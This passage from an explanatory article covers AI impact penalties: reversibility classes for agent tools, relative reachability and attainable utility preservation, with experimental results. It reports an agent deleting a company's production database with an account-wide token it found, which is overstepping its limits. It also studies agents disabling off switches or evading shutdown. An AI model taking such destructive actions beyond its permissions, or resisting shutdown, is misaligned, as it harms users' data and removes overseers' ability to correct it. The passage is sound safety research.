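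R2 includes both restoring what matters and compensation. In Waghmare and Sufi's example, an agent using the database program SQLite creates a table that numbers its own rows, then deletes it. An empty internal table for keeping count remains, so the database isn't exactly as it was, but hardly anyone would mind. Refunding a payment could also belong to R2, provided that the refund settles the matter at a known cost.

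Of the 203 tools that do more than read, 115 (about 57 per cent) are labelled irreversible. The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with the help of AI. The percentage counts tools, not uses, so it doesn't measure how often an agent does something irreversible.

Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. The new rating matched the draft for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and lower for six. For most of the sample, Sufi approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so this was not an independent check. Of the 34 tools labelled irreversible, 30 kept that label, but only one of the 31 labelled restorable kept its label, and the other 30 moved to a higher class. Part of the difference came from what the ratings assumed about outside observers and about who could carry out the recovery. Exact restoration seems much rarer when a rating takes into account who might have noticed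 the change.

### The same deletion can be reversible or not

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental firms use to run their business. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in a test environment. When its login details didn't match, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, to solve the problem. The deletion took about nine seconds. Crane wrote that new customer sign-ups and three months of reservations were gone.

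In Railway's own report of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that the agent had found a token on the user's machine that gave it access to the whole account. A person who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. But the agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate and had no undo. The command also made the customer's backups appear unavailable.

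But Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, and it recovered all the data. Crane said the recovery took less than half an hour once Railway's chief executive heard about the problem. It could not undo the roughly 30 hours of disruption to PocketOS and its customers.

The deletion was hard to recover by Waghmare and Sufi's criteria, because PocketOS depended on Railway's staff to get its data back. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, so a customer who notices in time can now undo the same command without the staff's help. The delay moved the action towards the restorable class without any improvement in the agent.

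A slightly different command can fall outside that protection. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had wiped a database's contents asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply called the two cases very different because Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of a whole volume, and this customer had deleted data inside one.

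Sometimes people can recover only the raw materials. In October 2026 the Swedish version of the reality show *The Challenge* lost the finished edit of its second season. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, relayed a newspaper report in which unnamed sources blamed an AI agent. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that the broadcaster, TV4, denied this and blamed human error. Tom's Hardware reported that the backup had failed but the original footage survived. The producers have to edit the whole season again, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027. Viewers may like the new version just as much, but the editors have lost months of work.

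Waghmare and Sufi found that whether closing a browser tab can be undone also depends on the circumstances. They typed text into a plain box on a web page, closed the tab without saving and reopened it with the browser's restore command. The text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text typed into a rich-text editor was lost in all three. Labeling the "close tab" tool as either reversible or irreversible will therefore be wrong for some users.

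### Undoing can erase other people's work

Restoring the starting state can destroy work that other people have done in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by letting an agent edit a text file, adding a later edit by someone else, and trying three ways to remove the agent's change.

The simplest undo method was to restore a saved copy of the whole file. Every time, this brought back the original text exactly but erased the other person's later edit. A more cautious method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent did. When someone had, it kept their edit but left the agent's mistake in place. The third method was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, the merge removed the agent's change and kept the other person's. When both had changed the same line, it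 stopped and left the file unchanged.

The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, and somebody added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but it also destroyed the row. A check that compared only the database's first and last states would have recorded a perfect recovery.

The result was worse in Git, a program that keeps the history of a software project. The agent saved a set of changes, and then a colleague saved another. The standard command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's entry from the current history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk.

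Waghmare and Sufi built these cases from small test files, so their experiments show that undoing an action can destroy work but not how often it does. The conditions are common, though, because any agent in a busy office shares its files with other people. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more of their work the agent would erase by restoring an earlier version.

Restoring the saved copy amounts to using a starting-state baseline, which compares the world with how it was before the agent began. Under this baseline, the colleague's new paragraph is another difference to remove. The merge is meant to produce the inaction baseline, which is the file as it would be now if the agent had never touched it. That is easy to work out when the edits are in separate paragraphs. When the colleague has rewritten the agent's own sentence, it can't be worked out from the saved versions, because nobody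 knows what the colleague would have written without that sentence.

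## How does relative reachability measure lost options?

If an agent is penalized for losing the ability to return to its starting state, rather than forbidden to lose it, it can make the omelette. But breaking the eggs already makes return impossible, so the agent can then smash the crockery without any further penalty. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the paper with the omelette example, proposed a penalty that keeps rising as the damage grows.

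It builds on a graded notion of reachability. The reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which the designer sets separately from the one for rewards. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.9, the reachability is 0.73 when the best route takes three steps, 0.12 when it takes twenty, and 0 when there is no route. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and $R$ is the probability of ever reaching $y$ under the best policy.

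This is also the value $V(x)$ for an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching $y$ and nothing otherwise. The reset policy in *Leave no Trace* learned to estimate a very similar value, but only with the starting state as $y$.

### One broken vase or a hundred

The simplest penalty based on reachability is the unreachability of the baseline:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t).$$

The penalty is 0 when the agent is in the baseline state and 1 when the agent can no longer reach that state. Because it can't exceed 1, an agent that breaks a hundred vases is penalized no more than one that breaks a single vase. If the task itself requires something irreversible, the penalty reaches its maximum during ordinary work and gives the agent no reason to be careful afterwards.

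Krakovna and colleagues tested this in Box, a small grid world modelled on Sokoban. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. The agent can also take a slightly longer route by pushing the box to the right, where it can still be moved. Both routes leave the agent on the far side of the box, so it can't restore the original arrangement.

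Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs. The longer route scores 1, and the shorter route, which leaves the box in a corner, scores 0. The agent with the unreachability penalty scored 0 with every baseline, the same as an agent with no penalty. Its penalty was at the maximum on either route, so it took the shorter one. The agent with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1 with every baseline, because a box in the corner rules out far more future arrangements than a box in the open.

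### Comparing every state

Relative reachability covers every state the agent might want to reach, not just the baseline state. For each state $s$, the designer compares how reachable it is from the baseline with how reachable it is now, and then averages the losses over the set $S$ of all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\right).$$

Suppose a room contains two vases and nobody can mend them. There are four possible states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. While both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four states. If it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so without discounting the penalty is 0.5. If it then breaks the second vase, it can reach only one state, and the penalty rises to 0.75.

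The average depends on which states the agent has lost, as well as how many. Krakovna and colleagues also compare a room in which only the first vase is broken with a baseline in which only the second is. The agent can reach two states from either room, but from the first it can't reach the state in which only the second vase is broken, so the penalty is 0.25. Counting the reachable states would show no change. They object to penalising a drop in "empowerment", a measure of how much control an agent has over its future, for the same reason, because an agent could destroy one option, create another and keep its empowerment constant.

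In that example the agent also gained a state, but the gain did not reduce the penalty. The formula replaces every negative difference with 0, so gains neither increase the penalty nor offset losses. If gains did increase the penalty, an agent that caught a falling vase would be penalized for all the options it had saved. In one experiment, agents with a penalty of that kind took a vase off a conveyor belt and then put it back, letting it break.

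However, ignoring gains can be unsafe. In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents using versions of relative reachability that counted only losses disabled the switch, while agents using versions that counted every difference left it alone. Disabling the switch gives the agent more options, so a penalty on losses doesn't discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also gets in the way of changes people want, so neither choice is safe in every case.

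### What discounting changes

Without discounting, only permanent losses count. If the agent breaks a vase that it could later mend, every state with a whole vase is still reachable, so the penalty is 0 even if the agent never mends it.

With discounting, delay counts as a loss too. Suppose mending the vase takes ten steps and $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, the value in the discounted experiments. Breaking the vase then lowers the reachability of a state with a whole vase from 1 to $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90, so the loss is about a tenth of what it would be if the damage were permanent. That may be enough to make the agent walk around the vase. But discounting also slightly penalizes harmless actions, such as walking to the far end of a corridor, because they leave some states further away.

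Discounting accounts for the time an agent needs to reach a state, but not for what else is lost in getting there. If the agent could replace the vase in one step by spending its owner's savings, the state with a vase would count as almost fully reachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a term for the reward an agent would give up along the way.

### The tenth vase is almost free

The penalty rises with every loss, but it doesn't rise evenly. An illustration that goes beyond the paper's two vases makes this clear. Suppose a room contains $n$ vases, each either intact or broken for good, and nothing else in it varies. There are $2^n$ states, and at first the agent can reach them all. After it breaks $k$ vases, it can reach only the $2^{n-k}$ states in which those vases are broken. Without discounting, the share it has lost is

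$$1 - \frac{2^{n-k}}{2^n} = 1 - 2^{-k}.$$

Breaking the first vase therefore adds a penalty of 0.5, whether the room contains two vases or two thousand. The total penalty is 0.75 for breaking two vases and 0.999 for breaking ten. The tenth vase adds about 0.001, roughly a five-hundredth of the penalty for the first.

This matters for a robot that has to both cook and cross the room. In the earlier examples, walking through the vase gained the robot 1.39 and the omelette was worth 7.29. If these are separate jobs in separate rooms, relative reachability handles both. The penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5, so any $\beta$ above about 2.8 protects it. The penalty for breaking six eggs is 0.98, so the cook makes the omelette for any $\beta$ below about 7.4. But if one robot breaks the eggs and then crosses the same room, breaking the vase adds only 1/128 to the penalty. Protecting the vase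 would take a $\beta$ of almost 180, which would rule out the omelette. Relative reachability therefore still has a milder form of the flaw that made unreachability useless, since an agent that has to do some irreversible work is penalized much less for whatever it breaks next.

The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the states. If the description records only how many of ten vases are intact, there are eleven states, and each breakage makes one more of them unreachable.

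| Vases broken, out of ten | Unreachability | Relative reachability, tracking each vase | Relative reachability, tracking only the number intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

Now the penalty for breaking the tenth vase is the same as for the first, but the agent can no longer tell the vases apart. If it has to break one, it has no reason to choose a supermarket vase over the grandmother's.

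A more detailed description can weaken the penalty. Suppose there is one vase, described only as intact or broken. Breaking it rules out one of two states, so the penalty is 0.5. Now suppose the description also records where the pieces lie, with 999 possible arrangements. If the agent can sweep the pieces from any arrangement into any other, breaking the vase rules out only 1 of 1,000 states, and the penalty falls to 0.001.

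### Which states to include, and how much each should count

Calculating relative reachability exactly requires the reachability of every state from every other. Ten vases give 1,024 states and about a million pairs, and twenty vases give about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the exact calculation is impractical for anything more complex than a grid world.

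Even in the grid worlds, the agent had to estimate reachability from experience. It began by treating every state as unreachable from every other, then added routes as it found them, assuming that actions have predictable results. An agent that learns this way receives no penalty for destroying an option it hasn't discovered yet. It also needed a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if it had done nothing.

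One proposed remedy is to compare only a set of representative states. Another is to give partial credit for reaching a similar state, so that an exact match earns 1 and a state at distance $\delta$ earns $e^{-\delta}$, which is 0.37 at a distance of 1. Somebody has to decide which states are representative in the first case and how similar two states are in the second. For example, a designer who sets the distance between a vase and a perfect copy at zero treats the original as worth no more than the copy.

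Krakovna and colleagues also suggest multiplying each state's loss by a weight $w_s$, because people often value some states much more than others. The weights could come from human feedback. In the example of the broken pieces, the state with the whole vase could get a large weight and the 999 arrangements almost none, which would restore the penalty for breaking the vase.

Weighting the states requires some information about what people value. But an unweighted measure isn't neutral either, because when every state counts equally, the features that the designer happened to describe in most detail dominate the average, whether or not anybody cares about them.

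In the interview with AXRP, Krakovna expected human preferences to enter mainly through the description of states, which should be "as coarse as possible" while still capturing differences that matter to people. If people prefer green vases to red ones, the description should include colours but not the positions of molecules. A household robot might learn such features from its chores, and Krakovna thought that weights might then be unnecessary. The example of the ten vases gives reason to doubt this, because even when the description lists each vase and omits molecules, and so contains only what people care about, the penalty for breaking the first vase is about five hundred times the penalty for breaking the tenth.

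Comparing sets of states, which Krakovna also mentioned, is a better remedy for that problem. For each of the ten vases, the designer can check whether the agent can still reach any state in which that vase is whole. The penalty for breaking $k$ of them is then $k/10$, and the agent still distinguishes one vase from another. However, somebody has to choose the ten conditions. Attainable utility preservation generalises the idea from reaching states to pursuing any goal.

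Krakovna saw one advantage in a separate penalty for damage, even if it has to draw on human preferences. Designers could examine that part of the reward on its own, which might make the agent's incentives easier to understand than if a single learned score covered everything.

### After the grid worlds

The experiments with relative reachability date from 2018 and 2019, and later researchers have mostly borrowed the idea of preserving options rather than the exact formula. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a much larger test world, concluded that both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. Their agent preserved its ability to pursue one learned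 goal, which avoided comparing every pair of states and let them move from worlds with dozens of states to worlds with billions.

*Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) dropped the baseline. Its agent learns a quantity that tends to rise with irreversible steps and is penalized when it rises. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, kept the baseline and justified the penalty by the tasks people might want done later. Its method is equivalent to relative reachability when actions have predictable results.

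*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures how many goals people could attain, whereas relative reachability measures which states the agent could reach. It requires a person's power in two independent parts of the world to add up, and together with its other assumptions this leads to a logarithm. Someone who can choose with certainty among $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. If the goals are the possible arrangements of the vases and delay doesn't matter, each broken vase removes exactly one bit, whether it is the first or the tenth.

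The work is theoretical. Its proposed agent maximises human power without comparing it to a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues had warned that an agent maximising its own empowerment would interfere with people's actions. An agent that maximises people's power might similarly try to stop them from using things up.

For agents that work through software tools, *Small agents should know what their tools do* uses tool labels instead of comparing states. Developers label each tool by its effect and list the data it reads and writes. A program can then replay an agent's actions and find every destructive one that the user hadn't confirmed. This takes little compute, but the labels don't measure how much is at stake, so deleting a trivial calendar entry counts the same as deleting an important one. The models also only partly applied what they had learned about confirmation to unfamiliar tools.

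In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) investigated whether agents can reach the states that would correct their mistakes. They collected 129 errors that agents had made while attempting tasks. They demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that 15 were impossible to fix, and could not settle the other 57. They then restored the situation just after each error and let other models continue.

The best model fully recovered in only 16 per cent of cases without help, and in 27 per cent with guidance on the repair. Full recovery meant both correcting the error and finishing the task, and the percentages include errors that nobody could have fixed. But for 12 of the 57 errors with a known fix, no model ever made the correction, even when Dokme and colleagues supplied a verified way to undo the error.

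Those 12 errors expose a weakness in the definition of $R$, which takes the maximum over all policies. A state counts as reachable if the best possible policy could get there, even if the agent itself never would. A designer who wants the penalty to reflect the agent's real chance of repairing its damage would have to estimate $R$ from the agent's own policy, as *Leave no Trace* did for returning to the start.

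## How does attainable utility preservation permit useful change?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) treats an option as a goal the agent could still pursue, whereas relative reachability treats it as a state of the world the agent can still reach. Under AUP, the agent may rearrange the world quite freely, as long as it could pursue a set of other goals about as well as if it had done nothing.

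Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency* presents the design of an agent as a repeated game, in which designers keep correcting the reward function and the agent optimises each new version. An ordinary mistake spoils one round, but a mistake like the broken factory machine spoils every later round as well. Many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that stays able to achieve many goals can probably still achieve the corrected one. Turner told AXRP in 2021 that the agent could be unaware of the human goal it was eventually supposed to pursue "and still come out on top in a sense".

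The argument depends on how much the goals overlap. The goal of keeping one particular vase overlaps with hardly any others, so preserving the ability to achieve a hundred unrelated goals gives little assurance that the vase will survive.

### The penalty and its scale

The designer gives the agent $n$ extra goals, each with its own reward function. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the attainable utility of goal $i$, the most reward the agent could still obtain for it by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and pursuing that goal from then on. The penalty adds up how far each attainable utility differs from its value under the no-op, which Turner and colleagues write as $\varnothing$:

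$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

Doubling all the extra rewards would double this sum without changing what any goal asks for. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by the agent's total ability to pursue the extra goals if it does nothing, assuming that all the extra rewards are positive:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing), \qquad r_{\text{AUP}} = r - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}.$$

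Here $r$ is the task reward, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, as $\beta$ did in the general formula.

Suppose a workshop robot's task is to fetch a drill from the storeroom, and it has three extra goals: painting, sweeping and drilling. If it does nothing, the goals are worth 10, 8 and 2. If it fetches the drill, they are worth 9, 8 and 5, because the robot is further from the paint but has a drill. The penalty is $1 + 0 + 3 = 4$ and the scale is 20. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the scaled penalty is $0.67 \times 4/20 = 0.134$. The task reward is 1, so the robot still gains 0.866 and fetches the drill.

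An action that ruined all three goals would have a penalty of 20, which would subtract 0.67 from the robot's reward. Losses alone can't subtract more than this in one step, since no goal can lose more than it was worth. For a task reward of 1, the robot would therefore wreck the workshop if no other way of doing the job had a smaller penalty. At this setting, AUP makes the agent prefer the less destructive of two routes, but it doesn't forbid the other.

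The penalty is small for changes that the agent can easily reverse. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues proved that if the agent can with certainty get from one state to another and back, taking at most $k$ steps each way, its attainable utility for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.97 and $k = 5$, this limit is 4.7, about a seventh of the largest possible difference. The agent can therefore push a crate aside to get past, but the penalty for wedging it in a corner may be much larger.

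AUP can also correct a weakness of relative reachability, which gave almost no penalty for breaking a vase once the cook had broken six eggs. Suppose there are seven extra goals, one for each egg and one for the vase, and each is worth the same while its object is whole and nothing once it is broken. The penalty for breaking all six eggs in one action is $6/7$ of $\lambda$. The vase then accounts for the whole remaining scale, so the penalty for breaking it is $\lambda$. In the earlier example, the short cut through the vase was worth 1.39 and the omelette 7.29. Any $\lambda$ between 1.39 and 8.5 therefore allows the omelette and saves the vase, which relative reachability could not do.

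However, the order of the jobs matters. If the robot crosses the room before it cooks, the vase is one of seven whole objects, and the penalty for breaking it is $\lambda/7$. Protecting the vase then requires a $\lambda$ above 9.7, which is too high for the robot to make the omelette. The designer could give the vase more weight than an egg, but only if they know that somebody values it more.

### Why gains count as well as losses

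AUP penalizes a rise in attainable utility exactly as it does a fall. Turner and colleagues explain that it isn't enough for the agent to be good at the goal it will eventually receive, because the designers also have to be able to give it that goal. An agent can't pursue any goal once it is shut down, so if it expects shutdown, hiding in the factory raises the attainable utility of almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, as the off-switch test of relative reachability showed. Because AUP uses absolute differences, avoiding shutdown incurs one of the largest penalties of any action available to the agent.

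Comparing a single step isn't always enough to detect this. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay switched on, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables the off switch within two steps. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, and attainable utility is calculated as if it would. Turner and colleagues calculate that disabling the switch immediately therefore has a penalty of only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. Their remedy is to simulate several steps ahead, comparing acting once and then doing nothing with doing nothing throughout. If the act is disabling the switch, the agent is still running at the end of the first simulation and off at the end of the second.

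Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, so it can discourage some useful work. In the drill example, three of the four points of penalty came from the robot getting better at drilling. Suppose instead that an action made the robot four times as good at everything, raising the three values to 40, 32 and 8. The penalty would be 60 and the deduction from the robot's reward would be 2.01, which is three times the deduction for ruining all three goals and more than the task is worth. The deduction would be the same whether the robot gained this ability by taking over the building's power supply, which should be discouraged, or by repairing the workshop's main machine, which is useful. Learning a skill, earning money and obtaining a password also make an agent more capable, and a useful assistant may have to do all three.

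A later theoretical account helps to explain what the designer gets for this price. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, imagine an agent that starts with a rough idea of its goal and learns the true one later. If the true goal has a probability $p$ of arriving at each step, the agent's best policy until then is to maximise, with a suitably adjusted discount factor,

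$$\bar r(s) + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_R(s)\right],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the rewards that the true goal might give, and the last term is the average attainable utility over those possible goals. If $p$ is 0.1, attainable utility has a weight of 0.11, and if $p$ is 0.5, it has a weight of 1. The sooner the designers expect to correct the agent, the more it should care about keeping its options open. An empty restaurant is in a similar position, since it should prepare for a range of orders before it knows what the first customer wants.

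This formula supports considering other goals, as AUP does, but it rewards gains in ability instead of penalising them. The difference comes from assuming that the correction will arrive whatever the agent does. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing the world with people might use its power to prevent the correction, or wander too far away to reach easily. The case for penalising gains is therefore strongest where the agent could resist its designers. If the agent could never do so, the penalty mostly discourages improvement.

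### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues published the first experiments in 2019, using five grid worlds they had built or borrowed. Each tests whether the agent makes one particular mistake. In Options, the short route irreversibly pushes a crate into a corner. In Damage, a person paces across the route and the agent may bump into them. In Correction, an off switch stops the agent unless it disables the switch. In Offset, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the mistake is to put the vase back afterwards. In Interference, the mistake is to block a pallet that is moving towards a person.

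The agent earned 1 for completing its task and lost 2 on a hidden score if it made the mistake. It normally had 30 extra goals, each of which assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, so none referred to crates, people or vases.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, learning without a model of the world | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
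| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

In Correction, the agent can't both reach its goal and leave the switch alone, so it passes only by accepting shutdown with its task unfinished. The agent without a model failed there because it compared only one step. The loss-only agent failed because staying on didn't reduce any attainable utility. The remaining AUP failures came from the choice of baseline.

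The results in the table are better evidence for counting gains and for the stepwise inaction baseline, which the full version of AUP used, than for measuring options by goals instead of states. They don't establish that goals are the better measure, because relative reachability was tested with the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise inaction baseline and absolute differences.

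In the four worlds with a goal square, the agent never reached that square when $\lambda$ was above 1. Reaching it ended the episode, and the agent couldn't pursue any extra goal after that, so every attainable utility fell to 0. The penalty then equalled the scale, which made the reward for finishing $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.67 the agent gained 0.33 by finishing, but with $\lambda$ above 1 it did better by standing still. Offset had no goal square, so this limit didn't apply there.

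The limit arises because the formula treats the end of a test episode like the agent's own destruction. A household robot that can do something else after finishing the washing-up would not face this limit, but an agent built to switch itself off after each job would.

When $\lambda$ was small, the agent in Options made the mistake with the crate again, so the useful values lay between the two extremes. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a strong penalty and lowering it until the agent becomes effective. Armstrong and Levinstein had feared that lowering a penalty this way might take an agent straight from doing nothing to being dangerous. That didn't happen in these worlds, but each contained only one thing to get wrong.

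### Why random goals worked, and where they might not

As few as five random goals were enough. If attainable utilities were unrelated, a designer would need to generate an enormous number of goals before one happened to resemble "leave the crate alone". Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal usually goes with the ability to pursue others.

In a larger world, using completely random goals can protect things very unevenly. Suppose that, in the room with ten vases, each goal gives each of the 1,024 possible arrangements a random reward between 0 and 1. If travel time doesn't matter, the agent can pick the best arrangement it can reach and stay there. The best of $N$ such rewards is $N/(N+1)$ on average. Breaking the first vase cuts the number of reachable arrangements from 1,024 to 512 but lowers the average only from 0.9990 to 0.9981, because one of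 the remaining arrangements nearly always suits the goal almost as well. Breaking the last vase leaves one arrangement instead of two and lowers the average from 0.67 to 0.50. This is the reverse of relative reachability, which penalizes breaking the first vase heavily and the tenth hardly at all.

### A larger and more chaotic world

SafeLife's worlds are much larger and follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. It earns nothing for green patterns, many of which are fragile. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

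The first experiments, in *SafeLife 1.0*, pointed to a trade-off between safety and useful work. A simple penalty on every changed cell almost always reduced performance, and when the penalty was large, the agents tended to do nothing and never completed their goals.

In their 2020 study, Turner and colleagues had the agent learn its single extra goal from experience. The agent first moved around at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the world into one number. That number was the reward for the extra goal, so nobody chose the goal for its connection with green cells. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal. After that, it trained on its task with the AUP penalty, while $\lambda$ rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

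The table compares it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Task reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells nearby | Higher | 28% of the ordinary agent's |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Building patterns, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Building patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 111% of the ordinary agent's | 39% |

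In two of the four tasks, the agent did both more useful work and less damage. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning, since it learned faster once the penalty began. So the result doesn't show that an agent that already performs its task as well as possible could become more cautious without doing less useful work.

The AUP penalty was least effective when the task was to destroy things. An AUP agent that had to remove red cells still caused three quarters of the ordinary agent's side effects. On that task, and when building among many green cells, an agent with a naive penalty on every changed cell caused less damage than the AUP agent but also earned less reward. AUP's advantage was greatest when the environment changed on its own. When yellow cells appeared at random, for example, these changes usually left the naive agent with no reward.

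The choice of extra goal also mattered. When Turner and colleagues used a random combination of the pixels in the agent's view as the goal, side effects fell by 48 per cent on one task but only a little on the other three. Using four or eight learned goals instead of one made the results worse, the opposite of what had happened in the small worlds, and the researchers could not explain why. When they raised the final $\lambda$ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

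The main comparison tested agents in the worlds where they had trained. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training worlds, although even the worst AUP setting caused fewer than the ordinary agent did. The penalty also can't prevent damage while the agent is learning, which matters more for a physical robot than for a simulated agent.

### What later researchers kept

More recent work has mostly kept AUP's formula and changed what goes into it. Attainable utilities are hard to calculate for an agent that writes software, so *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces them with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models or simple automatic critics. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between each overseer's score for an action and its score for a cautious default. In a test on software repairs, weaker overseers constrained a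 stronger agent that had harmful aims. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. But because the differences are absolute, as in AUP, an action that an overseer rates as safer than the default is penalized as much as one it rates as more dangerous by the same margin.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP to an assistant that can't observe the whole state of the world. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's assistant has a probability for each possible state, and the penalty is the average change in what it expects for each extra utility:

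$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{b}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i]\,\right|.$$

Here $b$ is the assistant's belief before the action and $b'$ is its belief afterward. Suppose one utility is 1 if the off switch works and another is 1 if the power supply is intact. If an action lowers the probability of a working switch from 0.95 to 0.75 and leaves the power supply alone, the penalty is 0.1. In the simplest, one-step version, the no-op is only an imaginary comparison that leaves the world exactly as it was, so any change that happens by itself during the step also counts toward the penalty.

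Nayebi places this penalty fourth among five utilities, after deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, and telling the truth, and ahead of doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no task reward can make up for violating a higher-ranked utility. This removes a danger in the original formula, where a large enough reward outweighs any penalty. It also makes the choice of extra utilities in the penalty more important. If one of them were keeping eggs whole, no omelette would be good enough to justify breaking an egg, even though the assistant could ask permission first.

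Nayebi proved that the best policy in the one-step game waits for human approval, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty. For longer tasks, Nayebi bounded the probability of failure when the assistant has learned its utilities imperfectly. Both theorems depend on good estimates of the five utilities. Nayebi notes that existing ways of estimating impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but that agents working for hours with tools will need richer training data.

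*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) identifies a more basic limitation of the original AUP method, which protects the agent's own options and not other people's. If the workshop robot locks its owner out and keeps the key, it can still paint, sweep and drill as well as before. Its penalty for those three goals is zero, although the owner can no longer do any of them. The paper instead proposes setting a limit on harm to the people affected and letting the agent pursue its objective only within that limit. Nayebi's utilities describe the world and not just the agent's abilities, so they could also cover the locked door, but only if somebody thought to include it.

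Turner has become much less confident in AUP, and by 2022 considered it pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence. Turner still found it remarkable that preserving the ability to achieve one random goal could produce caution in a complicated world. In a footnote to their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues warn that treating a reward function as an agent's goal can be misleading, because reward is better understood as reinforcing the computations that led to it during training. On this view, an AUP penalty encourages cautious habits without necessarily giving the agent the aim of preserving options, and those habits may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

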